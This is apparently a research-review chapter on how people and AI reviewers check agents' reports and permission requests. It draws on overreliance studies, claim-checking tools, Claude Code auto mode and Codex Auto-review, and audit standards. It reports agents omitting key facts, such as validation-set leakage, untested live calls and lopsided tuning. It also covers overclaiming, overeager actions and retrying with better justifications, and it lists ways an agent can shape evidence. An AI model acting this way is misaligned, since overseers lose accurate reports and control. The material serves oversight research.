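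Yang and colleagues suggest that a claim of success should specify the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. They apply this to the plugin that hung after its agent had promised a normal start. Their rewritten report credits the agent's test, in which initialisation with a simulated client took 19 milliseconds, but lists startup in the real program as still to be checked. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether reports in this form change what approvers decide.

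Judgements such as "removing this table is safe" cannot take this form, because no single record settles them.

### When people bother to check

A checkable account is of no use if nobody checks it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that accepting an AI's answer unchecked is often a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. The paper puts this in words, but a simple inequality captures the idea. An approver checks when

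*pdL* > *k*,

where *p* is the probability she gives to the work being bad, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal it, *L* is what she would lose by accepting bad work, and *k* is the effort of checking, in the same units as *L*.

Suppose an approver thinks that 5% of an agent's reports are wrong, and that she would spend 600 minutes on repairs after accepting a wrong one. Reading the whole trace takes 40 minutes and would reveal 80% of the problems. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 minutes, which is less than the reading time, so she skips it. If the agent cites the records behind its main claims, opening them takes 3 minutes and reveals half of the problems. The expected saving is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 600 = 15 minutes, so she opens them. She therefore accepts half as many bad reports as she would if her only option were to read the whole trace.

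An account that makes checking quicker can still lead to less checking. In the same inequality, *p* is the approver's estimate of the chance that the report is wrong, and a fluent, well-referenced report may lower it. If she comes to think that only 0.5% of such reports are wrong, the expected benefit of the quick check falls to 1.5 minutes and she skips that check too.

#### The maze experiments

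Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their idea in five online experiments with 731 participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. In some conditions, the AI also showed the path to its exit as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, that path always went through a wall.

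| Experiment | New participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and a highlighted path or none | The path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 170 | A written path ("left, up, right…") instead of a highlighted one | Overreliance was higher with the written path in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 31 | A path that stopped, or turned blue, at the wall it crossed | With the blue path, average overreliance was 0% |
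| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | The larger bonus reduced overreliance, and so did the highlighted path |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay participants would give up to get an explanation | They gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written ones |

The pattern fits the inequality. People can solve a 10-by-10 maze at a glance, so a highlighted path saves almost no effort. In a 50-by-50 maze, following the highlighted path is far easier than searching for the exit. A written path gives the same information, but the reader has to trace it square by square. In an exploratory analysis, it did no better than no explanation. The bonus in experiment 4 raised *L*.

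Two of these results are weaker than they look in the table. In medium mazes the estimate favoured the highlighted path, but the interval included zero, so there may or may not have been a small benefit. Only 15 people saw the blue path, each with about three wrong suggestions, so the 0% is based on about 45 decisions.

The framework might also show why explanations helped so little in earlier studies. Vasconcelos and colleagues point to tasks in which checking the explanation took about as much effort as answering the question. The medical students described earlier were perhaps in the same position, since it is hard to assess a list of symptoms that supports a diagnosis without working through the case. This interpretation was made after the fact, but it reconciles the two sets of results without assuming that either is wrong.

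The mazes were easier to check than an agent's work would be. The AI drew its path on a maze that it had not made and could not change, so its claim appeared directly on the evidence and every mistake was visible as a crossed wall. Participants had also seen the AI make mistakes in the practice rounds. When an agent summarises its own work in prose, the reader cannot check the claims against the evidence in this way. The nearest equivalent would be to display each claim beside the relevant part of the trace, but even then a mistake may not be recognisable as one.

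### People checking an agent's work on the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined a more realistic case. Its agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and displays its plan, a text description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two.

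In the first study, participants gave the agent predefined tasks and reviewed the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right figure. In another task, the agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart that contained only two. The participant believed the log, although they could have checked the browser.

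Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and some chose not to check even when they had doubts. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The researchers then tested three shorter kinds of summary, which they wrote by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited text linked each statement to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference, and participants spent longest on the specification. Flowcharts are best at showing the agent's process, and people who accepted a wrong answer often said that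 the process looked reasonable.

#### Faster and more confident

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. The new interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked both to highlighted passages and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the new interface and four with a copy of the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

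Participants took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 seconds with the old one. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new interface and 35 (72.9%) with the old one. The average confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published for each kind of judgement implies that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and so that the small gain in accuracy came from accepting two more correct answers rather than from catching more errors.

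When participants accepted a wrong answer, though, they were more confident in it with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. With only 12 participants, all of these estimates are rough. The interval for the time saving includes zero, the one for the difference in confidence barely excludes it, and the one for accuracy ranges from a moderate loss to a large gain. Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

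The way the researchers filled in the checklist may explain much of the result. They took the entries from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly wrote that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick that looked like the result of a check. Participants also tended to check the parts where a right answer was easy to recognise, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In terms of the inequality, the interface lowered *k* without raising *d*, and the extra confidence would lower *p* the next time.

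### Software that does the comparing

If people don't compare an agent's account with the trace, a program could do it for them. Yang and colleagues built one, called FaithDetector, on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It takes an agent's complete report and the record of the session up to that point, picks out the claims that can be checked against the record, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with supporting excerpts. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. FaithDetector found that the code loaded them only when the user clicked a button.

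Yang and colleagues give its performance as a macro-F1 of 93.06%. The measure starts from precision and recall. Precision is the share of FaithDetector's alarms that were correct (90.93%), and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it flagged (86.98%). F1 combines them as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 88.91% for unfaithful claims. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.21%, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. Averaging this way matters because about 80% of the claims were faithful. A program that called every claim faithful would be right 80% of the time and catch nothing, and its macro-F1 would be only about 44%.

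The baseline was the same model with the same records and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. It scored 80.42%, about 13 points lower than FaithDetector, and flagged only 59.71% of the unfaithful claims. So a good model with access to the trace doesn't check thoroughly unless directed to. FaithDetector's instructions came from the taxonomy of false claims described earlier.

In this sample, about 3.3% of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag were unfaithful, compared with about 20% of all claims. That is a much larger drop than an approver gets from reading a clean report. But the figures depend on human labels, which may contain the same mistakes the detector makes. Yang and colleagues recommend using the tool to support a reviewer, not to replace one.

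FaithDetector cannot verify a claim when the record lacks the evidence, and the evaluation excluded such claims. It can also flag reasonable inferences. In one case it flagged a claim because nobody had confirmed that a file existed, though a successful installation normally creates that file. Its main limitation is that it tests only what the report claims, so it misses any failure the agent leaves out. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents only to avoid false claims would favour omission.

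#### Looking for what the agent decided

Sun and colleagues published a system in October 2026 that starts from an agent's work instead of its report, so it can raise matters the report leaves out. Its input is either a code repository with the document describing the task, or a session trace. A program with no language model sorts this material into units, each joining a request, the actions that followed and the response, with links back to the source. The program then groups related units and connects the groups. An AI monitor reads the result and lists decisions the user should verify, with the evidence for each.

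On the 100 real sessions, the monitor had to identify the decision the user later objected to. All eight models tested cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence more often with this arrangement than when they read the raw trace. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 48% to 60%, but even the best models reached only 61%.

Sun and colleagues also measured false alarms, using 50 sessions with a decision worth disclosing and 50 without one. GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 94% of the first group and 84% of the second, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so its alarms were almost no evidence that a session contained such a decision. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, raised alarms in 54% and 16%, a ratio of about 3.4. Its alarms were useful evidence, but it missed nearly half of the sessions with a decision worth disclosing.

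Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models on the real sessions and found that the monitor's input had contained the relevant events every time, but the monitor had not identified them as important. Better organisation of the evidence will therefore not fix most of these misses.

### True citations and missing facts

Even a perfect check of every cited item leaves a weakness, because the agent chooses which claims to make and which evidence to cite. Sun and colleagues give three examples from trial runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on research tasks adapted from publicly documented problems.

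- Codex reported that a classifier's accuracy had risen from 71.67% to 75.00% after it added training data. Those were the measured scores. It did not mention that some of the added data came from the validation set, the examples used to measure the scores.
- Codex reported that four out of four checks of a connection to an outside service had passed, and named the file that recorded them. They had passed, but on a stored response. It had sent no live request.
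- Codex recommended one training method over another because its accuracy was 89.6% compared with 85.4%. It had tried the winner with well over a hundred settings and the loser with one, and did not qualify the comparison.

An approver who looked up these figures would have found them correct and might have trusted the conclusions more as a result. FaithDetector might flag the broad claim that one training method was better, since that claim goes beyond the evidence, but it would have no grounds to flag the numbers.

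Codex disclosed the missing fact in all three cases when Sun and colleagues ran it again with their system, which prompted it to inspect its own evidence before reporting. They ran each task only once with the system and once without it, so chance could explain some of the difference. Codex was also reviewing its own work. Self-review may help against carelessness, but it gives little protection against an agent that leaves things out because its training rewarded the appearance of success.

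Suppose an agent ran ten checks and one failed. If the approver picks three at random to inspect, she has a 30% chance of finding the failure. If the agent picks the three, her chance may be zero, however carefully she reads them. She learns little from three passing checks that the agent chose, because an agent that did bad work could often cite three as well. A participant in the Magentic-UI studies noticed the same limit in citations from web agents: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

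The approver can regain some control over what the justification covers by listing the requirements before the work starts. The agent then has to supply evidence for each one or state that it has none, which makes missing evidence easy to see. In the training comparison, requiring the agent to report how many settings it tried for each method would have exposed the problem.

She can also ask the agent to state whether its account is complete. In the example above, the trace cannot refute "These three checks passed", which is true, but a program can refute the false statement "These are all the checks I ran" by counting the checks in the trace, provided that the agent cannot alter it. Asking for such a statement turns a silent omission into an overclaim, which FaithDetector and similar tools are built to catch. The agent may still not disclose the omission. OverclaimBench asked agents to explain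 how they had scoped their reviews, and many still left out the gap. But an approver can treat a missing statement as a reason to look further.

Neither measure reveals a fact that the agent never considered. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed. Even a complete and accurate list of the agent's actions would not have contained the resident price, because the agent had not looked for one. In the later studies, some participants found errors by reading the list of assumptions, but the researchers had written that list, and an agent that writes its own can include only the assumptions it recognises as such.

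## What approval systems show their reviewers

An agent's final report can run to several pages, but its request for permission is often only a line or two. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows the request that appears when the agent wants to run a project's automated tests. Its main parts are:

| Part | Text on the screen | Who wrote it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | Bash command | Harness |
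| Description | Run the test suite | Agent |
| Command | npm test | Agent |
| Notice | This command requires approval | Harness |
| Answers | Yes; yes, and don't ask again for this command; yes, and switch to auto mode; no | Harness |

A request to run a shell command in Bash, a program that runs typed commands, shows the approver the command and the agent's description of it. The harness will run the command as shown, so the displayed command is accurate, although the approver may not understand it. The description is only the agent's claim about the command. If the agent wrote "Run the test suite" above a command that deleted the tests, the request would look just as orderly. Even an accurate description can omit something important. The command `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings define as its tests, and the request does not show whether the agent has changed those settings.

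OpenAI's Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, where it can normally edit only the project's files and cannot reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has to ask before it goes beyond those limits. When it asks, it gives a reason along with the command. In OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, the shell tool has a "justification" field, which the model fills in only when it asks for wider permissions. The field's instruction is "1-sentence explanation of why we want to run this command."

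This sentence is a rationale because it argues for the action, and it may be the only explanation the approver gets. Under one set of instructions in the Codex source code, visible in a change titled *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, when an important command fails because of the sandbox, the model should request approval with a justification and should not message the user first.

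An organisation can also have its own program answer these requests. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, the program receives the tool's name, the command and, when Codex has one, a "human-readable approval reason". Codex can also give it the location of the session transcript, so the program could check what the agent did earlier instead of relying on the stated reason.

Some approval requests include a fact from a third party. For example, Codex always asks for approval before using an outside app's tool that is labeled destructive. The label comes with the tool, so the agent cannot avoid asking by describing the action as harmless.

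### What people do with the requests

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone cannot show how well people review. Suppose 1% of requests are bad. An approver who accepts 98% of the good requests and none of the bad ones approves about 97% overall. Another who accepts 98% of good and bad requests alike approves 98%. Their approval rates differ by only one point, although the first approver stops every bad request and the second stops just 2% of them.

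The figure for plans is more informative because it shows that users do refuse proposals written entirely by an agent. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, and she is less likely to have a preference about one command in the middle of a job. The 39% therefore does not show how many approved commands users would have refused if they had read them closely.

Many users also choose not to see the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. At some point, 62% had switched off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. The quality of the agent's justification makes no difference when nobody sees the request. Some of these choices are still sensible, since a rule that covers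 only the test command removes a question with an obvious answer.

#### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, run in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

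Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The company published the totals and the number of disagreements in each direction. The remaining figures can be calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
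| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode, the AI reviewer, caught 89.0%. Using both would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than six. This suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise.

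The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Repetition seems to make people less careful, but most testers missed the command even early on.

The study did not vary the agent's justification, so it cannot show how much an agent's words contributed to the testers' mistakes. Anthropic does not say whether a description accompanied the planted command. A reassuring description could have misled the testers, or they may have approved the command without reading anything.

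The testers were probably less careful than some users would be, because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in this study. The company was also arguing for its own product, in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default on several subscription plans.

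Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to explain by the setting alone. The result is good evidence that auto mode catches more of the clearly dangerous commands than people who approve out of habit, but it doesn't show how auto mode compares with an engineer who carefully reads each command before it reaches her company's database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

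Its comparison of real sessions is weaker. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

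### What the two AI reviewers read

OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, called Auto-review. Requests go to the user unless Auto-review is turned on. Both systems replace the human approver with an AI model, but they give the model different information.

| Information | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed action | Yes | Yes |
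| Earlier tool calls | Yes | Relevant ones |
| Results of those calls | No | Relevant ones |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

Anthropic also removes the description attached to each tool call. For the test command above, its reviewer would see "npm test" and the user's request, but not "Run the test suite". A human approver using the same product sees that description.

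Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the reviewer so that the reviewer judges the agent's actions and the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier, or that the file it wants to delete is definitely its own. Hospitals tell a nurse not to look at her colleague's result before calculating the dose for the same reason.

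Anthropic removes tool results, which the agent does not write, because they may contain prompt injections. These are instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file to divert the agent, and they could also mislead a reviewer that read them. Anthropic adds that the reviewer rarely needs the results. For example, sending passwords to an address the user never mentioned goes beyond the user's request, whatever prompted the agent to try it.

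OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the other design. The reviewer is also a Codex agent, but it decides only whether one action may cross the sandbox boundary. It reads a compact transcript and the exact approval request, which presumably includes the agent's one-sentence justification. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. If an agent claims that a folder contains only temporary files, this reviewer can open the folder to check, while Anthropic's can judge only from the user's messages and the tool calls.

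OpenAI's reason for using a separate reviewer is similar to the reasoning behind dual control. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, point out that developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, so it is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A separate model has no task to finish, and its decisions are easier to evaluate and improve. They want the reviewer to consider the user's intent, the environment and the likely impact of the action. Tool results help it assess the environment and the impact, but neither OpenAI document explains why it also needs the agent's messages.

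A separate reviewer loses some of its independence when it reads the agent's messages. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands the user had not approved. They do not say whether the agent's prose caused this. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or could do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

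The difference also matters after a refusal, when both systems tell the agent why the reviewer blocked its action so that it can look for a safer way to continue. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half the time. But an agent could also retry the same action with a better justification. OpenAI instructs the agent not to seek the same outcome by a workaround, and monitors for attempts to game the reviewer. In Anthropic's design, a better justification makes no difference because the reviewer never reads it.

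### Anthropic's comparison of inputs

Before settling on this version of its reviewer, Anthropic tested others on a set of "overeager" actions, in which an agent tries to help the user but goes beyond what the user would approve.

| What the reviewer saw | Result |
| --- | --- |
| User's messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus the agent's messages and tool results | Worse performance |
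| Tool calls only | Fewest harmful actions missed, but blocked things the user had plainly asked for |

The last row shows why the reviewer needs to keep seeing the user's messages. Deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a code project) may be what the user wanted or a serious mistake. The command is the same either way, so a reviewer that sees only the command has to guess, and a cautious one will block it.

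The second row is the only direct evidence from either company on withholding the agent's words. It suggests that a reviewer can do better with less information. But Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the messages. The messages may have persuaded the reviewer, the tool results may have distracted it, or the transcript may have become too long to read well. Anthropic thinks the shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing, but this test cannot separate those two explanations.

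Separating the effect of the agent's messages from that of the tool results would take two more versions, one that adds only the messages and one that adds only the tool results. Padding the shorter transcript with irrelevant text would show how much of the effect comes from length. Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison. If it used the 52 real cases from its main evaluation, each case accounted for almost two percentage points, so a small drop could have been chance.

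The experiments on explanations described earlier make it plausible that the agent's written rationale contributed to the damage. But no one has published a measurement of how much an acting agent's rationale sways an AI approver in either product.

### Published error rates

Both companies publish figures for how often their reviewers miss harmful actions and block harmless ones. OpenAI gives the share of harmful actions its reviewer caught and the share of harmless ones it approved, and the table converts these into error rates.

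| Reviewer | What it judged | Sample | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Real tool calls by its employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless ones |
| Anthropic | Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic | Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| OpenAI | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Not given | Refused 0.9% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic overeager actions | Not given | Missed 9.7% |
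| OpenAI | Synthetic prompt injections | Not given | Missed 0.7% |
| OpenAI | Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test set | Not given | Missed 3.9% |

OpenAI illustrates its internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. OpenAI labels these numbers illustrative, so the actual sample size is still missing.

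The difference between Anthropic's 17% miss rate and OpenAI's 9.7% for overeager actions does not show that a reviewer does better when it reads the agent's messages. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it later, while OpenAI's cases were synthetic and may have been more obvious. Because Anthropic had only 52 cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

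The two reviewers also check different actions. OpenAI's reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. Anthropic's checks most shell commands and web requests, but not edits to the project's own files. The reviewers run on different models, and the companies may disagree about what counts as harmful. OpenAI's 0.7% figure covers three kinds of prompt injection. Across all the kinds OpenAI tested, its reviewer missed 9.8%, and OpenAI says this was mostly because those cases were not serious enough to block.

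Even a single reviewer's miss rate depends on how readily it interrupts the user. Anthropic's reviewer makes a quick first decision, then reasons at more length about the actions it was going to block. The second step reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Hiding the agent's prose from the reviewer does not prevent this mistake, because the reviewer is reading too much into the user's words.

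Anthropic commissioned one evaluation that included both auto mode and Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But when the Claude models ran without any reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so auto mode had very few attacks left to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without a sandbox or a reviewer. The test therefore mostly compares how well the models themselves resist attacks.

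### The case for and against withholding

The clearest drawback of withholding tool results is that the reviewer may not know how the agent got the target's name. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent asks to delete job abc123. If the agent looked up the user's jobs and found only that one, it is doing what she asked. If it picked the closest name from a list that included other people's jobs, or invented the identifier, it could destroy someone else's work. The proposed command is the same in each case. Anthropic withholds the results anyway to protect against prompt injection, though its incident log includes a case in which an agent chose a job by the closest name. In the invoice example, the reviewer might likewise not know what report.csv contained.

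Withholding the agent's messages could also make the user's words harder to interpret. If the agent asks "Should I remove the three old branches?" and the user replies "Yes, go ahead", the reply alone doesn't show the reviewer what the user agreed to. The harness could solve this by storing the question with the answer as a record of consent.

The agent's messages may also contain warnings. For example, it might write "I'm not certain this is the test database" just before it asks to delete a table. In the studies of final reports, admissions like this were much better evidence than claims of success, so a reviewer that reads none of the agent's prose misses the most useful part of it. The loss may be small in practice, since Greenblatt almost never saw an agent volunteer doubts about its work.

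One compromise would be to let the agent's words count only against an action. A first reviewer would decide from the user's messages and the tool calls. A second would read the agent's messages and could turn an approval into a refusal, but not the reverse. The agent would then gain nothing by reassuring the reviewer, but its warnings could still stop an action. Anthropic similarly regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a complement to its reviewer, because the reasoning may reveal a harmful purpose behind an action that looks innocent. However, as with confessions, training the agent on which requests succeeded could discourage these warnings.

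A system cannot withhold everything the agent writes from the reviewer. When an agent gives part of a job to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's session. A reviewer in that session would treat the agent's words as the user's authorisation. Anthropic therefore also reviews the instruction when the agent delegates the work, while the user's real request is still available for comparison.

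The case for withholding the agent's explanation is weaker when the approver is human, since she may need a description to understand a long command. A second model, given only the command, could write that description instead. It might still make mistakes, but it would not be justifying its own work.

A reviewer can also get more context without reading the agent's account. By August 2026 Anthropic had started giving its reviewer some facts about the environment. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, the reviewer sees which changes exist. Before the agent uploads code, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

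Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by adding context of this kind and rules for handling data, and Apollo Research tested it before and after the change. The updated reviewer missed 7% of synthetic attacks, down from 12%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The new rules may account for part of the improvement, but the reviewer improved without seeing any of the agent's explanations.

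## Evidence the agent cannot shape

When Anthropic's harness shows the reviewer which unsaved changes a command would discard, the agent doesn't write that information or decide whether the reviewer sees it. But the agent has some influence over most evidence about its work, and how much the reviewer can rely on that evidence depends on the kind of influence.

### Four powers and a test of relevance

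Suppose an agent has changed a program, and the approver wants to know whether the program still works. The agent can shape the evidence in four ways:

- It can write the evidence, by typing "All 212 tests pass."
- It can select the evidence, by running the tests five times and passing on the one run without a failure.
- It can alter the evidence, by editing the results file before anyone opens it.
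- It can choose the conditions that produce the evidence, by running the tests on an empty database, where the faulty code never runs.

Evidence is independent only if the agent has none of the four powers over it, because even one can be enough to spoil a result. Suppose a correct program passes an unreliable test 95% of the time and a faulty one passes it 30% of the time. If the test runs once, a pass is 0.95/0.30 ≈ 3.2 times as likely from a correct program as from a faulty one. If the agent may run the test up to five times and submit a single pass, a correct program will almost always pass at least once, but a faulty one will too with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. The ratio falls to 1.2, about the same as for a clean report in OverclaimBench, even though the approver sees a genuine result.

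Evidence that the agent cannot influence must also be relevant to the claim, which means it would probably look different if the claim were false. For example, a backup log that the agent has no way to influence may still be for the wrong database.

The table applies both tests to five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Agent writes it? | Selects it? | Alters it? | Chooses the conditions? | What it bears on |
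| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | What the agent claims |
| Test the agent wrote and ran | The test, but not the result | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Whether the program does what the agent chose to test |
| Harness log | The commands, but not the results | Not if the approver gets all of it | Not if it is stored out of reach | Partly | What the agent did |
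| Test run by a separate system | No | No | Not if it cannot reach that system | Hardly | Whether the program passes those tests |
| Direct check of the resulting state | No | No | Not the reading, but it made the state | Partly | What the files or data contain now |

The harness log records results accurately, but the agent decides which commands to run, so a log with no failed tests may come from an agent that avoided the tests it expected to fail.

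A direct check of the state doesn't have this problem. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) call an agent's success verifiable if evidence outside the model's narrative can establish it. They want systems to compare the observed state with what the user asked for, instead of asking the model whether it succeeded. But the final state may not reveal what else the agent did. If an agent repaired a file and also emailed a copy to a stranger, the file will look correct, and only the log will show the email.

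An agent's private reasoning is an intermediate case. It fails the first test because the agent writes it, but the agent does not write it for the approver and may have less reason to make it flattering. OpenAI's monitor relied on such reasoning when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol knew it had not verified an equation. As with final reports, an admission in the reasoning is much better evidence than silence, and silence could be even weaker evidence if developers trained models to produce reasoning that monitors accept.

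### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors check accounts that a company's managers have prepared, and the same managers keep most of the records behind them. The US standard on audit evidence, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. It sets out how the source of evidence generally affects its reliability:

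- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.
- Information that the company produced is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that reaches her indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies, whose reliability depends on the controls over how they were converted and kept.

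The standard treats relevance separately, as the relationship between the evidence and the statement under test. Relevance depends partly on timing and level of detail. For example, a bank balance from June is weak evidence of how much cash a company held in December.

Under AS 1105, asking the company's staff is also not enough by itself to support a conclusion, and collecting more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. The same limits apply to an approver who questions an agent. Asking it three times whether it is sure only adds three statements from the same source.

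The international standard, ISA 500, takes a similar approach. The British version, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), has the auditor consider whether information from the company is accurate, complete and detailed enough for her purpose. It also counts some missing information as evidence, such as managers' refusal to make a statement the auditor requested. An approver can likewise count an agent's missing statement of completeness as evidence.

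The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, published a draft revision of ISA 500 in August 2026. Comments are due by 15 December, according to its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for the last quarter of 2027.

A newer paragraph of AS 1105 covers outside information that the company being audited passes on electronically. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should have prevented a change. The paragraph applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). An agent that pastes a payment service's reply into its report is passing on outside information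 in much the same way, and could have cut a line from the reply.

#### Who sends the question and who receives the answer

If a company says that it has $2 million in a bank account, the auditor can ask the bank. Auditors call this a confirmation. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses which balances to confirm, sends the request directly to the bank and receives the reply directly, so the company has no opportunity to alter the reply on the way.

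The standard covers several ways this can go wrong. If the bank sends its reply to the company, the auditor must ask the bank to resend it to her, and she treats the request as unanswered if nothing arrives. If she uses an intermediary to carry the messages, she must check whether the company could override the intermediary's controls, and avoid the intermediary if so. She should also consider whether the party she is asking has a reason to mislead her.

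AS 2310 notes that a blank form, which asks the bank to fill in the balance, may give more reliable evidence than a form that already states the amount. For the same reason, hospitals tell nurses not to announce "this is 210 mg". But blank forms take more effort to answer, so fewer come back. For cash, the auditor can also read the balance on the bank's secure website instead of sending a form.

These rules have to be enforced. An SEC document on the new version of AS 2310 mentions enforcement actions against auditors who broke the existing rules on confirmations, including the requirement to keep control of the confirmation process.

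### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its reported cash did not exist. The money was supposed to be in escrow accounts that a trustee in Singapore managed for Wirecard. The accounting firm EY had audited Wirecard for almost a decade without finding a major problem.

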